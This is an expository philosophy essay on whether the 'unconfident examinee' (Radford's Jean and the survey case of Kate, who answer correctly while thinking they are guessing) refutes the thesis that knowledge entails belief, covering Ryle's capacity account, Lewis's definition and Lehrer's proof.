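# The Unconfident Examinee: Can Someone Know What They Do Not Believe?

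## The case and the thesis it challenges

One of the oldest questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge, is what a person needs, besides being right, in order to know something. Almost every answer includes belief. Someone who knows that snow is white surely believes it. The entailment thesis is the general claim that, necessarily, whoever knows that p also believes that p, where "p" stands for any statement that is true or false. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford published what remains the best-known attempted counterexample, a story about a man who gives correct answers in a history quiz while sincerely thinking that he is guessing. Radford held that the man knows these answers but does not believe them. People who give a right answer they once learned, while thinking they are only guessing, are now called unconfident examinees, and philosophers still disagree about what they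 know and believe.

### The entailment thesis

The thesis concerns propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. Knowing a person or a city is a different matter, and so perhaps is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Twentieth-century philosophers often discussed propositional knowledge by way of a list of three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives in its usual form. A person S knows that p if and only if

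- p is true;
- S believes that p; and
- S is justified in believing that p.

This is the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. If someone feels sure, for no reason, that a tossed coin will land tails, and it does, they had a true belief but did not know it would.

The analysis combines two claims, that the conditions together are enough for knowledge and that each of them is necessary. Gettier (1963) persuaded most philosophers that they are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet he does not know. Many philosophers responded by looking for a fourth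 condition, but they kept belief as one of the conditions. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, trace the entailment thesis from Plato's *Theaetetus* through these repairs to Timothy Williamson, who stopped trying to analyse knowledge into parts but still accepted that knowing entails believing. So the thesis does not depend on the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and a good counterexample to the thesis would be a problem for nearly every theory of knowledge.

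An invented case can refute the thesis as well as a real one can. The thesis is that knowing something necessarily involves believing it, so one possible person who knows something without believing it is enough to show that the thesis is false.

The thesis has many adherents but has had few explicit arguments in its favour. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, complain that its defenders mostly treat it as obvious and wait for someone to produce a convincing counterexample. Moon's *Knowledge and Belief* collects four arguments for it. The most influential generalises from clear cases of knowledge, in all of which the person also clearly believes. Two more, from Jason Stanley, rest on how sentences sound. "He knows the butler did it, but he doesn't believe he did it" sounds inconsistent. It also sounds redundant to say that he knows the butler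 did it and then add that, in fact, he believes it, as we would expect if knowledge requires belief.

The remaining argument, from Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri, starts from how people challenge assertions. "You don't know that", "That isn't true" and "You don't believe that" are all fair complaints. The rule that people should assert only what they know would explain all three if knowing requires both truth and belief, because a speaker who lacks either would be breaking the rule. Without the entailment thesis, one would need a separate rule about belief.

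These arguments are not equally strong. The generalisation from clear cases cannot be used to dismiss a counterexample, because a counterexample would overturn it. The arguments from language are more independent, though a sentence that sounds wrong without context might still be true of somebody in odd circumstances. Moon remarks that critics have seriously challenged only the generalisation and that the other arguments deserve more attention than they have had.

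Some apparent counterexamples, unlike Radford's, depend on a figure of speech and are easy to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Walter, who comes home to find that his house has burned down and says "I don't believe it." He knows it has burned down because he can see it. But he also believes it, since he will soon phone his insurance company, which would be strange if he did not. His words express how hard the fact is to take in. People also say things like "Fred doesn't believe it. He knows it." Keith Lehrer, who gave the entailment thesis its name, compared this with saying that a building is not a house but a mansion. The speaker means that the building is more than just a house, and likewise that Fred does more than just believe.

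### Jean and Kate

A. D. Woozley had sketched the idea in 1952. He observed that if knowing requires being sure, then examiners at oral examinations have credited many candidates with knowledge they did not have, since examiners give marks for right answers even when the candidate doubts them. Rose and Schaffer quote this remark as the outline of the later case, but Woozley aimed it only at the claim that knowing requires being sure. Some philosophers did include that requirement in their definitions. A. J. Ayer's version of the three-part analysis, one of those Gettier discussed, has "is sure that" in place of "believes", and *Is the Definition of Knowledge Circular?* quotes a definition from elsewhere in which Woozley himself lists being sure among the conditions of knowing. But a person can believe something without being sure of it, so Woozley's example does not threaten the entailment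 thesis. Radford developed the example and used it to argue that knowing does not require belief either.

In his version, Tom proposes to quiz Jean, a French Canadian, about English history. Jean sincerely says that he doesn't know any, but reluctantly agrees to try. He needs prompting, hesitates, and is fairly certain that his answers are wrong. Yet he correctly gives 1603 as the year Elizabeth I died and 1066 as the year William the Conqueror landed. He is surprised at how many answers he gets right. When he learns that 1603 is correct, he says he may have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere". Jean did in fact learn some English history at school, and he vaguely recalls this towards the end of the conversation.

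In Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Jean answers five out of ten questions correctly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which renames him Albert, he answers most of them correctly. Either score is far better than chance, because Tom does not offer a choice of dates, and someone picking years at random from a few centuries of English history would almost never be right. Radford took the correct answers as evidence that Jean had learned these facts and had not forgotten them. However, if Jean got five out of ten wrong, his replies were no more likely to be right than wrong.

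Most of the recent discussion concerns a different examinee, Kate, from a version of the case that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel rewrote for a survey. Kate has spent many hours studying for a history exam. The last question is what year Queen Elizabeth died. Kate has reviewed the date many times and even recited it to a friend a few hours earlier, so she is relieved to see the question and waits for the answer to come to her. Before it does, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics. She tries hard to recall the date but can't. She tells herself that she will just have to guess, and writes "1603". Most respondents said that Kate knew the answer, but only a minority said that she believed it.

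The two stories have the same outline, but they differ in ways that matter for the verdict.

Jean has forgotten that he ever learned the date. When a number occurs to him, he has no reason to trust it, because as far as he can tell he never studied the subject. Kate is sure that she learned it. If she were calmer, she could reason that a year that comes to mind so soon after all that revision is quite likely to be right.

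Kate had also been doing well on her exam up to the last question, while Jean gets some answers right and others wrong, and hesitates over all of them. So there is more reason to think that Kate's answer comes from a reliable memory. Ambardekar makes the related point that Kate clearly has enough evidence to know the date, while it is much less clear that Jean does.

Kate's trouble is also temporary. Rose and Schaffer find it natural to imagine that she will recall the date readily once the panic has passed, perhaps later that day. She seems to have believed the right answer before the exam, when she recited it to her friend, so one can ask whether she still believed it after the teacher's announcement. Jean's denial has no such temporary cause. Before Tom had asked him a single question, he denied knowing any English history, and he might have gone on denying it for the rest of his life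 if Tom had never asked.

These differences make it easier to say that Kate knows the date, but also that she believes it. A verdict about her therefore does not apply to Jean without further argument. The defender of the entailment thesis has the harder task, because they must answer both cases, while Radford needs only one that works.

### Belief and credence

Whether either examinee lacks belief depends on what "belief" means. A woman who looks out of the window, sees wet pavements and thinks that it is raining has an occurrent belief, a thought she consciously endorses at that moment. While she is asleep that night, she still believes that seven and five make twelve. This is a dispositional belief, one that a person holds even when not thinking of it. Rose and Schaffer describe dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement. They point out that a normal adult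 has known since childhood that seven and five make twelve, but has consciously thought so on only a few occasions.

If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know almost nothing, and in a dreamless sleep they would know nothing. So a sensible version of the entailment thesis has to be about dispositional belief. The examinee's failure to think "Elizabeth died in 1603" with conviction therefore does not refute the thesis on its own. A defender of Radford also has to show that the examinee lacks the dispositional belief.

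Dispositional belief differs from a mere disposition to believe, though the two are easily confused. A man in a windowless room would believe that it was raining as soon as he stepped outside and got wet, but until then he is only disposed to believe it. Similarly, Jean accepts the date once Tom has confirmed it, but that by itself may show only a readiness to take Tom's word.

Philosophers also speak of credence, a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A football supporter who thinks that her team will probably win might have a credence of 0.7 that it will. She need not believe outright that it will win, because outright belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is closer to having settled the question. Jean's credence in 1603 must be lower than hers, and well under a half if he is fairly certain that his answer is wrong. It could still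 be higher than his credence in any other single year, which would make 1603 his best guess. He can also think that 1603 is probably wrong without having a view about which year is right.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute comes down to three claims:

- The examinee knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.
- The examinee does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.
- Knowledge entails belief.

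Each of the three claims has some appeal, and any two are consistent. But if the examinee knows the date, and knowledge entails belief, then the examinee believes it, which contradicts the claim that the examinee does not. Anyone drawn to all three must give one up or show that a word changes meaning between them.

Radford rejects the entailment thesis. He supports his claim that Jean knows by arguing that Jean remembers. He says little about Jean's lack of belief, presumably because, as Ambardekar suggests, he thought Jean's behaviour made it plain. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also reject the thesis, but more cautiously. They hold that some people definitely know something but either do not believe it or are on the vague border between believing and not believing it.

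Others deny that the examinee knows. Lehrer granted that Jean in a sense "knows the correct answer", but argued that Jean does not know that Elizabeth died in 1603, because he does not know that his answer is correct. Radford would reject that inference. David Armstrong, another early critic, thought the case too unclear to test an analysis of knowledge. He wanted philosophers to build their theory on firmer evidence and then see what it implied about Jean.

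Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate knows the date, but argue that she also believes it. They say she has lost only the occurrent belief and keeps the dispositional one, which her panic masks roughly as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. They think philosophers who concluded that she lacks the belief were attending to how she felt, which is a guide only to occurrent belief.

The problem may also lie in the word "believes". Baumann (2019) argues in *Knowledge Requires Belief* that we ordinarily say someone believes something only if their conviction reaches a certain strength, and that knowing the same thing can require less conviction if the person's training and evidence are good enough. In his example, a nervous pupil correctly answers a question about the structure of DNA. The pupil's conviction is too weak for us to say that he believes his answer, but strong enough, given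 his preparation, for him to know it. On this account, the pupil does not believe his answer in the everyday sense, but knowledge can still entail belief if "belief" means only as much conviction as knowledge requires.

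## The view that the examinee knows without believing

### Radford's argument

Radford argues briefly that Jean knows the date. Jean remembers from school that Elizabeth died in 1603, and if he remembers it, he knows it. According to Ambardekar, this is the most sustained defence of Jean's knowledge in the 1966 paper. Critics have attacked the step from remembering to knowing, but the argument has some force even while that step is in dispute. A second man who never had a history lesson might also say "1603", thinking that he is guessing. He would be right that he was guessing, and his answer would be correct by luck. Jean feels just as this man does, but his answer comes from something he learned, so he can sincerely say he is guessing and still be mistaken.

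The case that Jean does not believe the date rests on his behavior. Someone who believed that Elizabeth died in 1603 would normally be willing to say so without prompting, bet a little money on it, and use it to work out something else, such as whether she lived to hear of the Gunpowder Plot in 1605. Jean would presumably do none of this before Tom tells him that he is right. He is also surprised to be right, and people are not usually surprised to hear something they already believed, though his surprise may be at his own success rather than at the date. Moreover, Jean is fairly certain that his answers are wrong, so if he believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, he would also be fairly certain that she did not. People do sometimes hold conflicting beliefs, but there seems little reason to find a conflict here unless one already assumes that knowing requires believing.

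Radford still read the case this way in 1970, and in 1988 he answered philosophers who found it unconvincing. Armstrong had complained that the case was too unclear to serve as a test, and Radford replied that "perhaps it is a clear case" (quoted by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel). He thought so few philosophers saw it that way because they had learned the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief with other kinds of case in mind, and had taught it to their own students in the same way. "A restricted diet of examples has fed their essentialism", he wrote. By essentialism he presumably meant the conviction that everything we call knowledge must share the same essential features.

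This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the entailment thesis as obvious, since a principle will seem obvious to people who have only looked at cases that fit it. It does not show that Jean is a real exception, because Radford's opponents could say that he had spent too long thinking about one odd example. But the charge leads to a prediction, which Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested in their survey. If philosophical training explains the usual verdict, people without it should often say that an examinee knows the answer but does not believe it.

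They also reject Armstrong's advice to put unclear cases aside until we have a theory. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one implies that some people will clearly know a thing while it is unclear whether they believe it. If we find such people, that is evidence for that theory. So Jean and Kate could help us decide between theories even if neither is a clear case of knowledge without belief.

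### Capacities and tendencies

In 1977 David Annis complained that critics of the entailment thesis had no alternative account of knowledge and belief. He thought people rarely give up a well-established principle because of a few anomalies unless they have something to replace it with. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel accept the complaint and look for a replacement in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

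Ryle argued that "know" and "believe" describe different kinds of disposition, and that philosophers were wrong to suppose that they stand for things that happen in the mind. "Know" is a capacity verb. To say that someone knows something is to say that they can get it right. Ryle pointed out that we credit a child with being able to tell the time only if she regularly gives the time that the clock shows, not if she calls out times at random. "Believe" is a tendency verb. It describes how someone is apt to act and react, and does not imply that they have got anything right.

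Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, explains the contrast between believing and knowing by what makes each disposition succeed. A man who merely believes that the ice is thin may tell people so, and he will be right if it happens to be thin. A man who knows that the ice is thin tells people so because it is true. It is no accident that he is right, because his disposition is to get it right.

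Ryle did not claim that a person could have the capacity without the tendency, though this seems a natural next step. Joseph Margolis took that step in 1973, writing that we can credit people with knowledge for certain skills even if they lack the corresponding thoughts and beliefs. In 2002 Robert Shope proposed an analysis of knowledge that requires a certain kind of power instead of belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel compare knowing a fact with knowing how to juggle. Someone may be able to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Likewise, they suggest, it is as though knowing something requires only having the information stored and available to guide what we do, while believing it requires using the information with some consistency. They say "as though" because they are wary of picturing the mind as a storeroom.

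The tendency involved in belief affects how we think as well as how we act. *The Dispositional Analysis*, a Gifford lecture on belief, points out that we use what we believe as a premise in all kinds of inferences, not only in deciding what to do. So a person who never drew conclusions from a proposition would lack a large part of what believing it normally involves, even if they repeated it whenever asked.

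Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel apply the distinction to several people besides Kate. One is Juliet, a professor who insists that student athletes are as capable as anyone else. Her department chair has just found this in a study, and in her own records the athletes do slightly better than the rest. Yet she still explains the basics to them as if they were slow, and she is surprised when one of them writes the best essay in the course. She could act on what she has learned, but she usually doesn't. Tim, by contrast, loudly denies that his wife is having an affair, despite plenty of evidence, including a confession that he insisted was a joke. But he has become anxious when she comes home late, and he pictures her at dinner with a stranger. Ben read an email about a closed bridge and planned a detour, but the next morning he drives straight towards the bridge, tapping along to his music.

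In all of these cases, as in Kate's, more respondents said that the person knew than said that the person believed. The variety helps a defender of Radford, because Kate's case alone might be explained by exam nerves or by the odd things people mean by "guess". Juliet is neither nervous nor guessing, so if she too knows something she does not fully believe, the explanation has to be more general.

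### Applying the account to Kate

Kate recited the date correctly to her friend before the exam, so she could recall it then. Panic either destroyed this ability or only made it hard to use, and her correct answer suggests that it survived. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel add the condition that the answer must come from the right kind of trace of her earlier learning. If she had written "1603" because it was the number on her locker, she would have been right by luck, and her answer would have been no evidence that she could still recall the date. If the answer did come from her revision, she has what knowledge requires, on their account.

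However, the written answer is only evidence of the capacity. If the capacity is what matters, Kate would have known the date even if she had left the space blank, as long as she still had the memory and could use it once she calmed down. This fits how people often talk, since a student who remembers the answer five minutes too late will say "I knew that!"

There is a complication about what exactly Kate has a capacity to do. Longworth, following John Hyman and Michael Kremer, takes Ryle to mean that knowledge is a capacity to act in the light of the facts. In an example from Jennifer Hornsby, Edmund is skating on a pond and keeps to the edge because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend had no idea whether it was thin and only wanted to keep him away. The ice is in fact thin, but that is not why Edmund keeps to the edge, since its being thin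 had nothing to do with what his friend told him.

Kate has a better connection with the truth than Edmund, if the material she revised from was reliable. But she does not treat the date as a fact when she writes it down. She writes a number because she has to write something, so it is doubtful that she is acting in the light of the fact that Elizabeth died in 1603. A defender can reply that Kate still has the capacity to do so but is failing to use it properly. Longworth quotes Aristotle's remark that someone who knows grammar can contemplate it whenever he wishes, "so long as nothing external hinders him". Panic is not exactly external, but it is the sort of hindrance that a person soon gets over.

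Kate's belief is harder to assess, because some of her tendencies suggest that she believes the answer and others suggest that she doesn't. During that last minute she would not tell a classmate that Elizabeth died in 1603, or would say so only while warning that it was a guess. If another question gave Elizabeth's year of birth and asked how old Elizabeth was when she died, Kate would regard the age she calculated as a guess too. If she saw that the student beside her had written "1605", she might well change her answer. But she did choose 1603 over every other year, and she would probably state it without hesitation an hour later. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel therefore suggest that Kate may be best regarded as on the vague border between believing the answer and not believing it. They concede that perhaps nobody could have the capacity needed for knowledge without at least a little of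 the tendency needed for belief.

Their conclusion is therefore weaker than Radford's. If Kate knows the date but there is no definite answer to whether she believes it, the entailment thesis is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Ambardekar, writing about a different examinee, argues that a critic needs no more than this, because the thesis requires belief wherever there is knowledge, and such a person has something short of full belief. At the least, no one can then argue that Kate must believe the date simply because she knows it.

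Jean's doubt has no temporary cause, so it is easier to argue that he lacks the belief. But it is harder to argue that he has the capacity, because he gets only half of his answers right, and a child who read the clock correctly only half the time could not tell the time. Radford's defender can best reply that each date is a separate piece of knowledge. Jean may have retained 1603 and 1066 and lost the dates he got wrong. To find out, Tom would have to ask him about Elizabeth again on several days, without telling him whether he was right, and see whether he kept saying 1603. Radford does not say what would happen.

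### Lewis's timid student

A definition of knowledge can also omit belief. In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) proposed such a definition and allowed in passing that a timid student may know an answer without being confident enough to believe it.

His definition also leaves out justification, and one of his reasons for this applies to Jean. People often learn something on good evidence, forget the evidence, and go on knowing it. They can also know which name goes with a face without being able to say which features they recognize. So Jean's inability to give a reason for saying 1603 need not count against his knowing the answer.

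On Lewis's definition, a person knows that p if and only if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except for possibilities that we are properly ignoring. A person's evidence consists of their perceptual experience and memory, and it eliminates any possibility in which these would be different from what they actually are. When you look at a wet street, your experience eliminates every possibility in which you are seeing a dry one. It does not eliminate the possibility that somebody put a hallucinogen in the tap water, but in everyday life we may properly ignore that.

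Lewis then gave rules about what we may ignore. We may never ignore the possibility that is actual, which is why nobody can know something false. The difficulty comes from another rule, the Rule of Belief, which forbids us to ignore any possibility to which the person gives more than a negligible credence. Suppose a timid student has a credence of 0.3 that Elizabeth died in 1603. Her remaining 0.7 goes to possibilities in which Elizabeth died in some other year. We may not ignore these, so the student knows the date only if her evidence eliminates all of them. That seems too much to ask of someone who thinks she is probably wrong. The rule appears to bring back a requirement of belief that the definition had left out.

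The short note *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome* explains how Kate can still know the answer. She has to give some credence to possibilities in which her evidence differs from her actual evidence. This fits her quite well. She doubts her answer mainly because she thinks she is making it up, so in the possibilities that worry her, her memory does not contain the date. But her memory does contain it, so her evidence eliminates those possibilities, though she does not realise this. Her evidence does not eliminate possibilities in which her memory is the same and the date is still wrong, perhaps because of a misprint in her textbook. She gives these hardly any credence, so the Rule of Belief does not stop us from ignoring them.

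The explanation works only if a memory that Kate cannot consciously bring to mind counts as part of her evidence. If her evidence included only what she can consciously recall, it could be the same in a possibility in which she had forgotten the date entirely, and so it would not eliminate that possibility. Lewis says that it doesn't matter whether a person can put into words what their experience and memory give them, but this does not imply that they need not be aware of it at all. Still, the explanation has the advantage of showing why knowledge without belief should be rare. We normally have a fairly good idea of what evidence we have, and the timid student is unusual in being wrong about hers.

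*Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome* goes on to argue that Lewis's definition still separates knowledge too far from belief. People with Anton's Syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Suppose that such a patient has no visual experience and is convinced that she can see. Her evidence then rules out every possibility in which she can see, so by Lewis's definition she knows that she is blind. Yet it seems much more natural to say that she does not know it.

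Someone who thinks of knowledge as a capacity can agree about the patient and still hold that Kate knows the date. The patient's lack of visual experience does not help her get the facts right. She will say that she can see however often we ask her, and she will act accordingly. Kate, by contrast, gets the date right because of what is in her memory. So having evidence that excludes every other possibility may not be enough for knowledge, because the person must also be able to make some use of it.

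### Two general objections

The cases so far will not persuade a philosopher who thinks that knowledge without belief makes no sense. One reason to think this is that knowledge seems to be an achievement of the mind. A claim may be true and supported by excellent evidence, but a person does not know it unless their mind has taken hold of it. Kate would not know the date of Elizabeth's death just because she had a book in her bag that contained it.

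Radford's defender can accept nearly all of this. Kate learned the date, she has retained it, and it leads her to write the right answer, none of which is true of a date in an unopened book. The objection shows that knowledge requires some psychological connection with the fact, and the capacity account supplies one. To reach the entailment thesis, the objector must also show that this connection has to amount to belief. Rose and Schaffer would say that Kate's connection with the date already is dispositional belief. But if having information available were enough for believing it, Juliet would believe without qualification that her athletes are as capable as her other students, and how she treats them would be irrelevant. Many people will find that hard to accept. Both sides think that Kate has retained the date and can use it, so their disagreement here is about belief.

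The other general objection is Stanley's point that "he knows it but he doesn't believe it" sounds inconsistent, but in some settings it doesn't. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel begin their paper with a scene from a 1918 play by Eugene O'Neill, about an old man who keeps watch for a ship that sank three years earlier. He was the first to hear that a whaler had sighted the wreck. His son tells the doctor that his father knows the ship is lost "but he won't believe", because he could not go on living if he did. An audience has no trouble understanding this. Anyone who replies that the son is speaking loosely needs a reason for taking his sentence loosely and the contradictory-sounding one strictly.

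The capacity account also helps explain why the sentence sounds wrong without a story around it. People who can get a fact right usually rely on it too, so when we hear that someone knows something, we imagine a person who does both. The second half of the sentence then contradicts part of what we imagined. It sounds even worse in the first person. If Kate said "I know that she died in 1603, but I don't believe it", her readiness to assert the date would be a sign that she believed it. And if Kate is an in-between case, it is too strong to say flatly that she does not believe the date. "She knows it, but she doesn't quite believe it" is more accurate and sounds less contradictory.

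A critic may still suspect that these sentences are acceptable only because "believe" has a special meaning in them. The philosopher Mark Phelan, commenting in 2010 on an early report of the survey by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, suggested that people sometimes use "believe" to mean "strongly believe". If so, someone who denies that Kate believes the date may mean only that she has no strong conviction about it, and she might still believe it in the weaker sense that matters to epistemologists. Schwitzgebel replied by asking what it is to believe something strongly. If it is to be confident, then Juliet may well have a strong belief, yet most people said that she did not believe what she professed. It could instead be to be disposed to act on something in a wide variety of situations. Schwitzgebel agreed that people find this disposition missing, but he doubted that philosophers mean, or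 ought to mean, anything less by "belief".

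## The view that the examinee does not know

Most defenders of the entailment thesis have agreed with Radford that the examinee does not believe the answer, but have concluded that the examinee does not know it either. Rose and Schaffer list Lehrer, Jones (1971), Sorensen (1982) and Stout (2006) as holding this view. If their only reason were that knowledge requires belief, they would be begging the question, since the case is supposed to test whether it does. To deny that the examinee knows, they need a reason that someone undecided about the thesis could accept.

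### Lehrer's proof

Lehrer tried to supply such a reason in his 1968 paper "Belief and Knowledge", in the form of a proof. It concerns anyone who has correctly said that p and knows that they have said it, as both Jean and Kate have. Calling this person S, the premises are:

1. If S does not believe that p, then S does not believe that they know that p.
2. If S does not believe that they know that p, then S does not know that their answer is correct.
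3. If S does not know that their answer is correct, then S does not know that p.

It follows that if S does not believe that p, S does not know that p. Jean does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603, so he does not believe that he knows it. He therefore does not know that "1603" is correct, and so does not know that she died that year.

The first premise is hard to deny, because anyone who thinks they know something also thinks it is true. This holds for Kate too, although she could well tell herself "I know that I know this!" in the middle of her panic. She would then believe that she knows what year Elizabeth died, without believing that she knows it was 1603.

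There is also a good argument for the last premise. If Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 and knows that he has just said so, it seems he need only combine the two to know that he has answered correctly. Moon notes that Radford would still reject this step. Radford could also give a reason: to combine the two, Jean would have to use the date as a premise, and people do not normally reason from things they do not believe. If knowledge without belief exists, we should expect people not to combine it with other things they know.

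Radford could also object to the middle premise, the only one that goes from a lack of belief to a lack of knowledge. The premise is that someone who does not believe that they know the date cannot know that their answer is correct. The obvious explanation is that nobody can know that their answer is correct without believing that it is. But this applies the entailment thesis to a different proposition, and someone who doubts the thesis has no reason to grant it here.

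So the proof is unlikely to persuade anyone who already agrees with Radford, but it does show that his view implies one of two things that sound strange. Either Jean knows that his answer is correct while being fairly certain that it is wrong, or he knows when Elizabeth died and what he said but does not know that he said the right thing.

Lehrer's last two premises imply that anyone who knows that p, and knows that they have said that p, believes that they know it. This is weaker than the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, which many philosophers reject. Lehrer did not need the stronger principle, but some of the objections to it also apply to the weaker one.

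In *Knowing That One Knows*, Segal describes a husband whose wife is dogmatic about politics. She always votes Republican and refuses to discuss the candidates. He talks about politics with other people but never raises it with her, because he wants to avoid a quarrel. Yet when a friend mentions her dogmatism, he sincerely protests that she is as open-minded as anyone. Segal argues that the husband believes his wife is dogmatic, has excellent evidence for it and knows it, but believes that he has no such belief. So he does not believe that he knows it either.

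This case is a problem for Lehrer's proof, though not a counterexample to the entailment thesis, since on Segal's description the husband believes what he knows. The proof also requires the husband to have *said* that his wife is dogmatic, which he has not done in Segal's case, but we can add this. Suppose he calls her dogmatic as a joke, thinking that he is saying something absurd. He has then said something true and knows that he has said it, but he does not believe that he knows she is dogmatic. If Segal is right that he does know this, at least one of Lehrer's last two premises is false.

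### Knowing the correct answer

Lehrer conceded that Jean knows the correct answer, which is that Elizabeth died in 1603, but denied that Jean therefore knows that she died in 1603. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 2, Truth and Acceptance* (Mattey, 2002) explains that, for Lehrer, we say in a quiz that people know the correct answer even if they guessed it. Knowing the correct answer in this sense does not imply knowing that the answer is correct, and Lehrer thought that only the latter amounts to knowing when Elizabeth died.

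Mattey objects that if we use "know" that loosely, we may as well say that Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603, since he said so when Tom asked him. Lehrer would have done better to hold that Jean, strictly speaking, does not know the correct answer either. That seems right, and he would give up little by holding it, since he could still explain why people at a quiz say otherwise.

In later work Lehrer called Jean a borderline case, like a colour between red and orange that we may call by either name. But he also argued for saying that Jean does not know the date, and Mattey takes this to mean that Lehrer did not really think the case was borderline. Lehrer's argument was based on what we use knowledge for. In science and in practical life, people put claims forward, others criticise them, and everyone then relies on the claims that survive. Jean cannot contribute the date to this process,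 because he would neither put it forward nor defend it. Lehrer concluded that Jean once knew the date and that this knowledge "has vanished", even though Jean can still produce the right answer.

Lehrer also explained why other philosophers think that Jean knows. We often explain a right answer by saying that the person knew it, and Jean did not get the answer right by luck. To show that not getting an answer by luck is a poor guide to knowledge, Lehrer adapted an example from Armstrong. A man says that Elizabeth died in 1306 and sticks to it under questioning. His answer is not an accident either, because he has a faulty memory of the date. But nobody would explain his answer by saying that he knows when Elizabeth died.

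The example shows that an answer can come from memory rather than luck without being knowledge. It does not show that Jean lacks knowledge, since the other man's error is enough to explain why he does not know. Mattey adds that Jean uses his memory competently and the other man does not. In ordinary speech we credit people with knowledge for this sort of competence, and Mattey thinks this is a respectable notion of knowledge, even if science depends on a more demanding one. If he is right, Lehrer has defended the entailment thesis only for the more demanding kind. Radford could agree with Lehrer about that kind and still maintain that Jean has ordinary knowledge without belief.

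### Jean's missing reasons

If Tom asked Jean why he said 1603 and not 1605, Jean would have no answer. Lehrer (1990), in *Theory of Knowledge*, treats "How do you know?" as a test of whether someone has knowledge or merely correct information. You do not know the time if you read it from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Lehrer thinks that even a working clock does not give you knowledge if you have no idea whether it works. Similarly, he says that if he has correct information in his memory but can no longer tell whether he is remembering it or imagining it, he is "ignorant of the matter", and Jean is in the same position.

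But Lewis's remarks about forgotten evidence suggest that being unable to give a reason does not always count against someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* give a simpler example. Most people are justified in believing that five and five is ten, even though they have never tried to justify this belief and would probably struggle to.

But people who cannot explain why five and five is ten still find it obvious that it is. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a date usually still feels that they remember it, and that feeling gives them some reason to trust the date. Jean lacks even this, because "1603" does not feel to him like something he remembers. So if knowledge requires grounds that a person could become aware of by reflecting, as many philosophers think, Jean does not know when Elizabeth died.

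Kate has more evidence for her answer. She could answer "How do you know?" by saying that she had memorised the date for the exam, but she is not relying on this when she writes her answer. Ambardekar notes that many philosophers connect knowledge with believing something *because of* one's good reasons for it, not just having them. So a critic can still object that Kate does not base her answer on her reasons, though not that she has none.

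Externalists deny that a person who knows must have accessible grounds. They hold that knowledge depends on the right connection between a belief and the facts, and that the person need not be aware of this connection. On one such view, I know that I am seeing something red because a red object is causing me to believe it. An externalist can say that Jean answers "1603" because his teacher told the class the right date, and that it does not matter that he has forgotten the lesson. Tom's question would then show only that Jean cannot defend his answer.

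Externalists can also object that Lehrer requires too much for knowledge. A small child who reads the time from a working clock seems to know what time it is, even if she has never wondered whether clocks are reliable. Lehrer says that he is not concerned with the sort of knowledge we attribute to small children and animals, and that it is "profitless" to argue over the word. But adults also often take in information without assessing it. Mattey observes that if we evaluate little of the information we receive, then on Lehrer's theory we know little.

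However, externalism by itself does not show that Jean knows. Externalists usually replace the justification condition but keep the belief condition. They hold that a true *belief* counts as knowledge if it has the right sort of cause, so on their view, if Jean has no belief about the date, the lesson did not give him knowledge of it. To help Radford, an externalist would have to apply the causal requirement to Jean's answer or memory instead, and then explain why a telephone that stores a correct number does not know the number.

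### The dilemma about doubt

Jean also differs from the child with the clock in having doubts. Ambardekar sets out a dilemma for anyone who thinks Jean can know the date despite them. If there is a good reason for his doubt, that reason is a *defeater*, which takes away the support his evidence would otherwise give his answer, so he does not have enough evidence to know. If there is no good reason, he is irrational to doubt an answer for which he has sufficient evidence. This irrationality may be a symptom of a deeper fault in how his mind works, and we should hesitate to say that a mind with such a fault has knowledge.

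Jean has a good reason for his doubt, since as far as he can tell he never studied English history. He did study it, but a mistaken reason can still be a defeater. Suppose you see that a wall is red, and a trustworthy friend then tells you that it is white and lit by a red lamp. You are no longer justified in believing that the wall is red, even if your friend is wrong about the lamp.

Radford can reply that Jean does not need justification, because remembering is enough. Towards the end of the conversation, Jean vaguely recalls having learned some English history. If he had recalled this before Tom told him that 1603 was correct, he would have had some reason to trust his answer. Radford would say that Jean had found out that he knew the date all along, while Lehrer would say that he might now be in a position to know it again. The story itself does not seem to settle the disagreement, since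 they agree about what Jean had in his memory and when he came to trust it.

Radford's Jean does not clearly remember his history lessons. If he did, and still distrusted every date that occurred to him, his doubt would be unreasonable and a lasting feature of how he thinks about the subject, and we might well wonder whether he knew any of it.

Kate's panic gives her no evidence that 1603 is the wrong year. The teacher's announcement has nothing to do with Elizabeth. Kate may still have some reason for doubt, because her mind has gone blank and she feels as if she is guessing. People who feel that way usually are guessing, so she has a reason to doubt that her answer comes from her revision. But her recent revision is a reason to trust the answer, so she has more doubt than her evidence supports, and it is not clear that she has a defeater.

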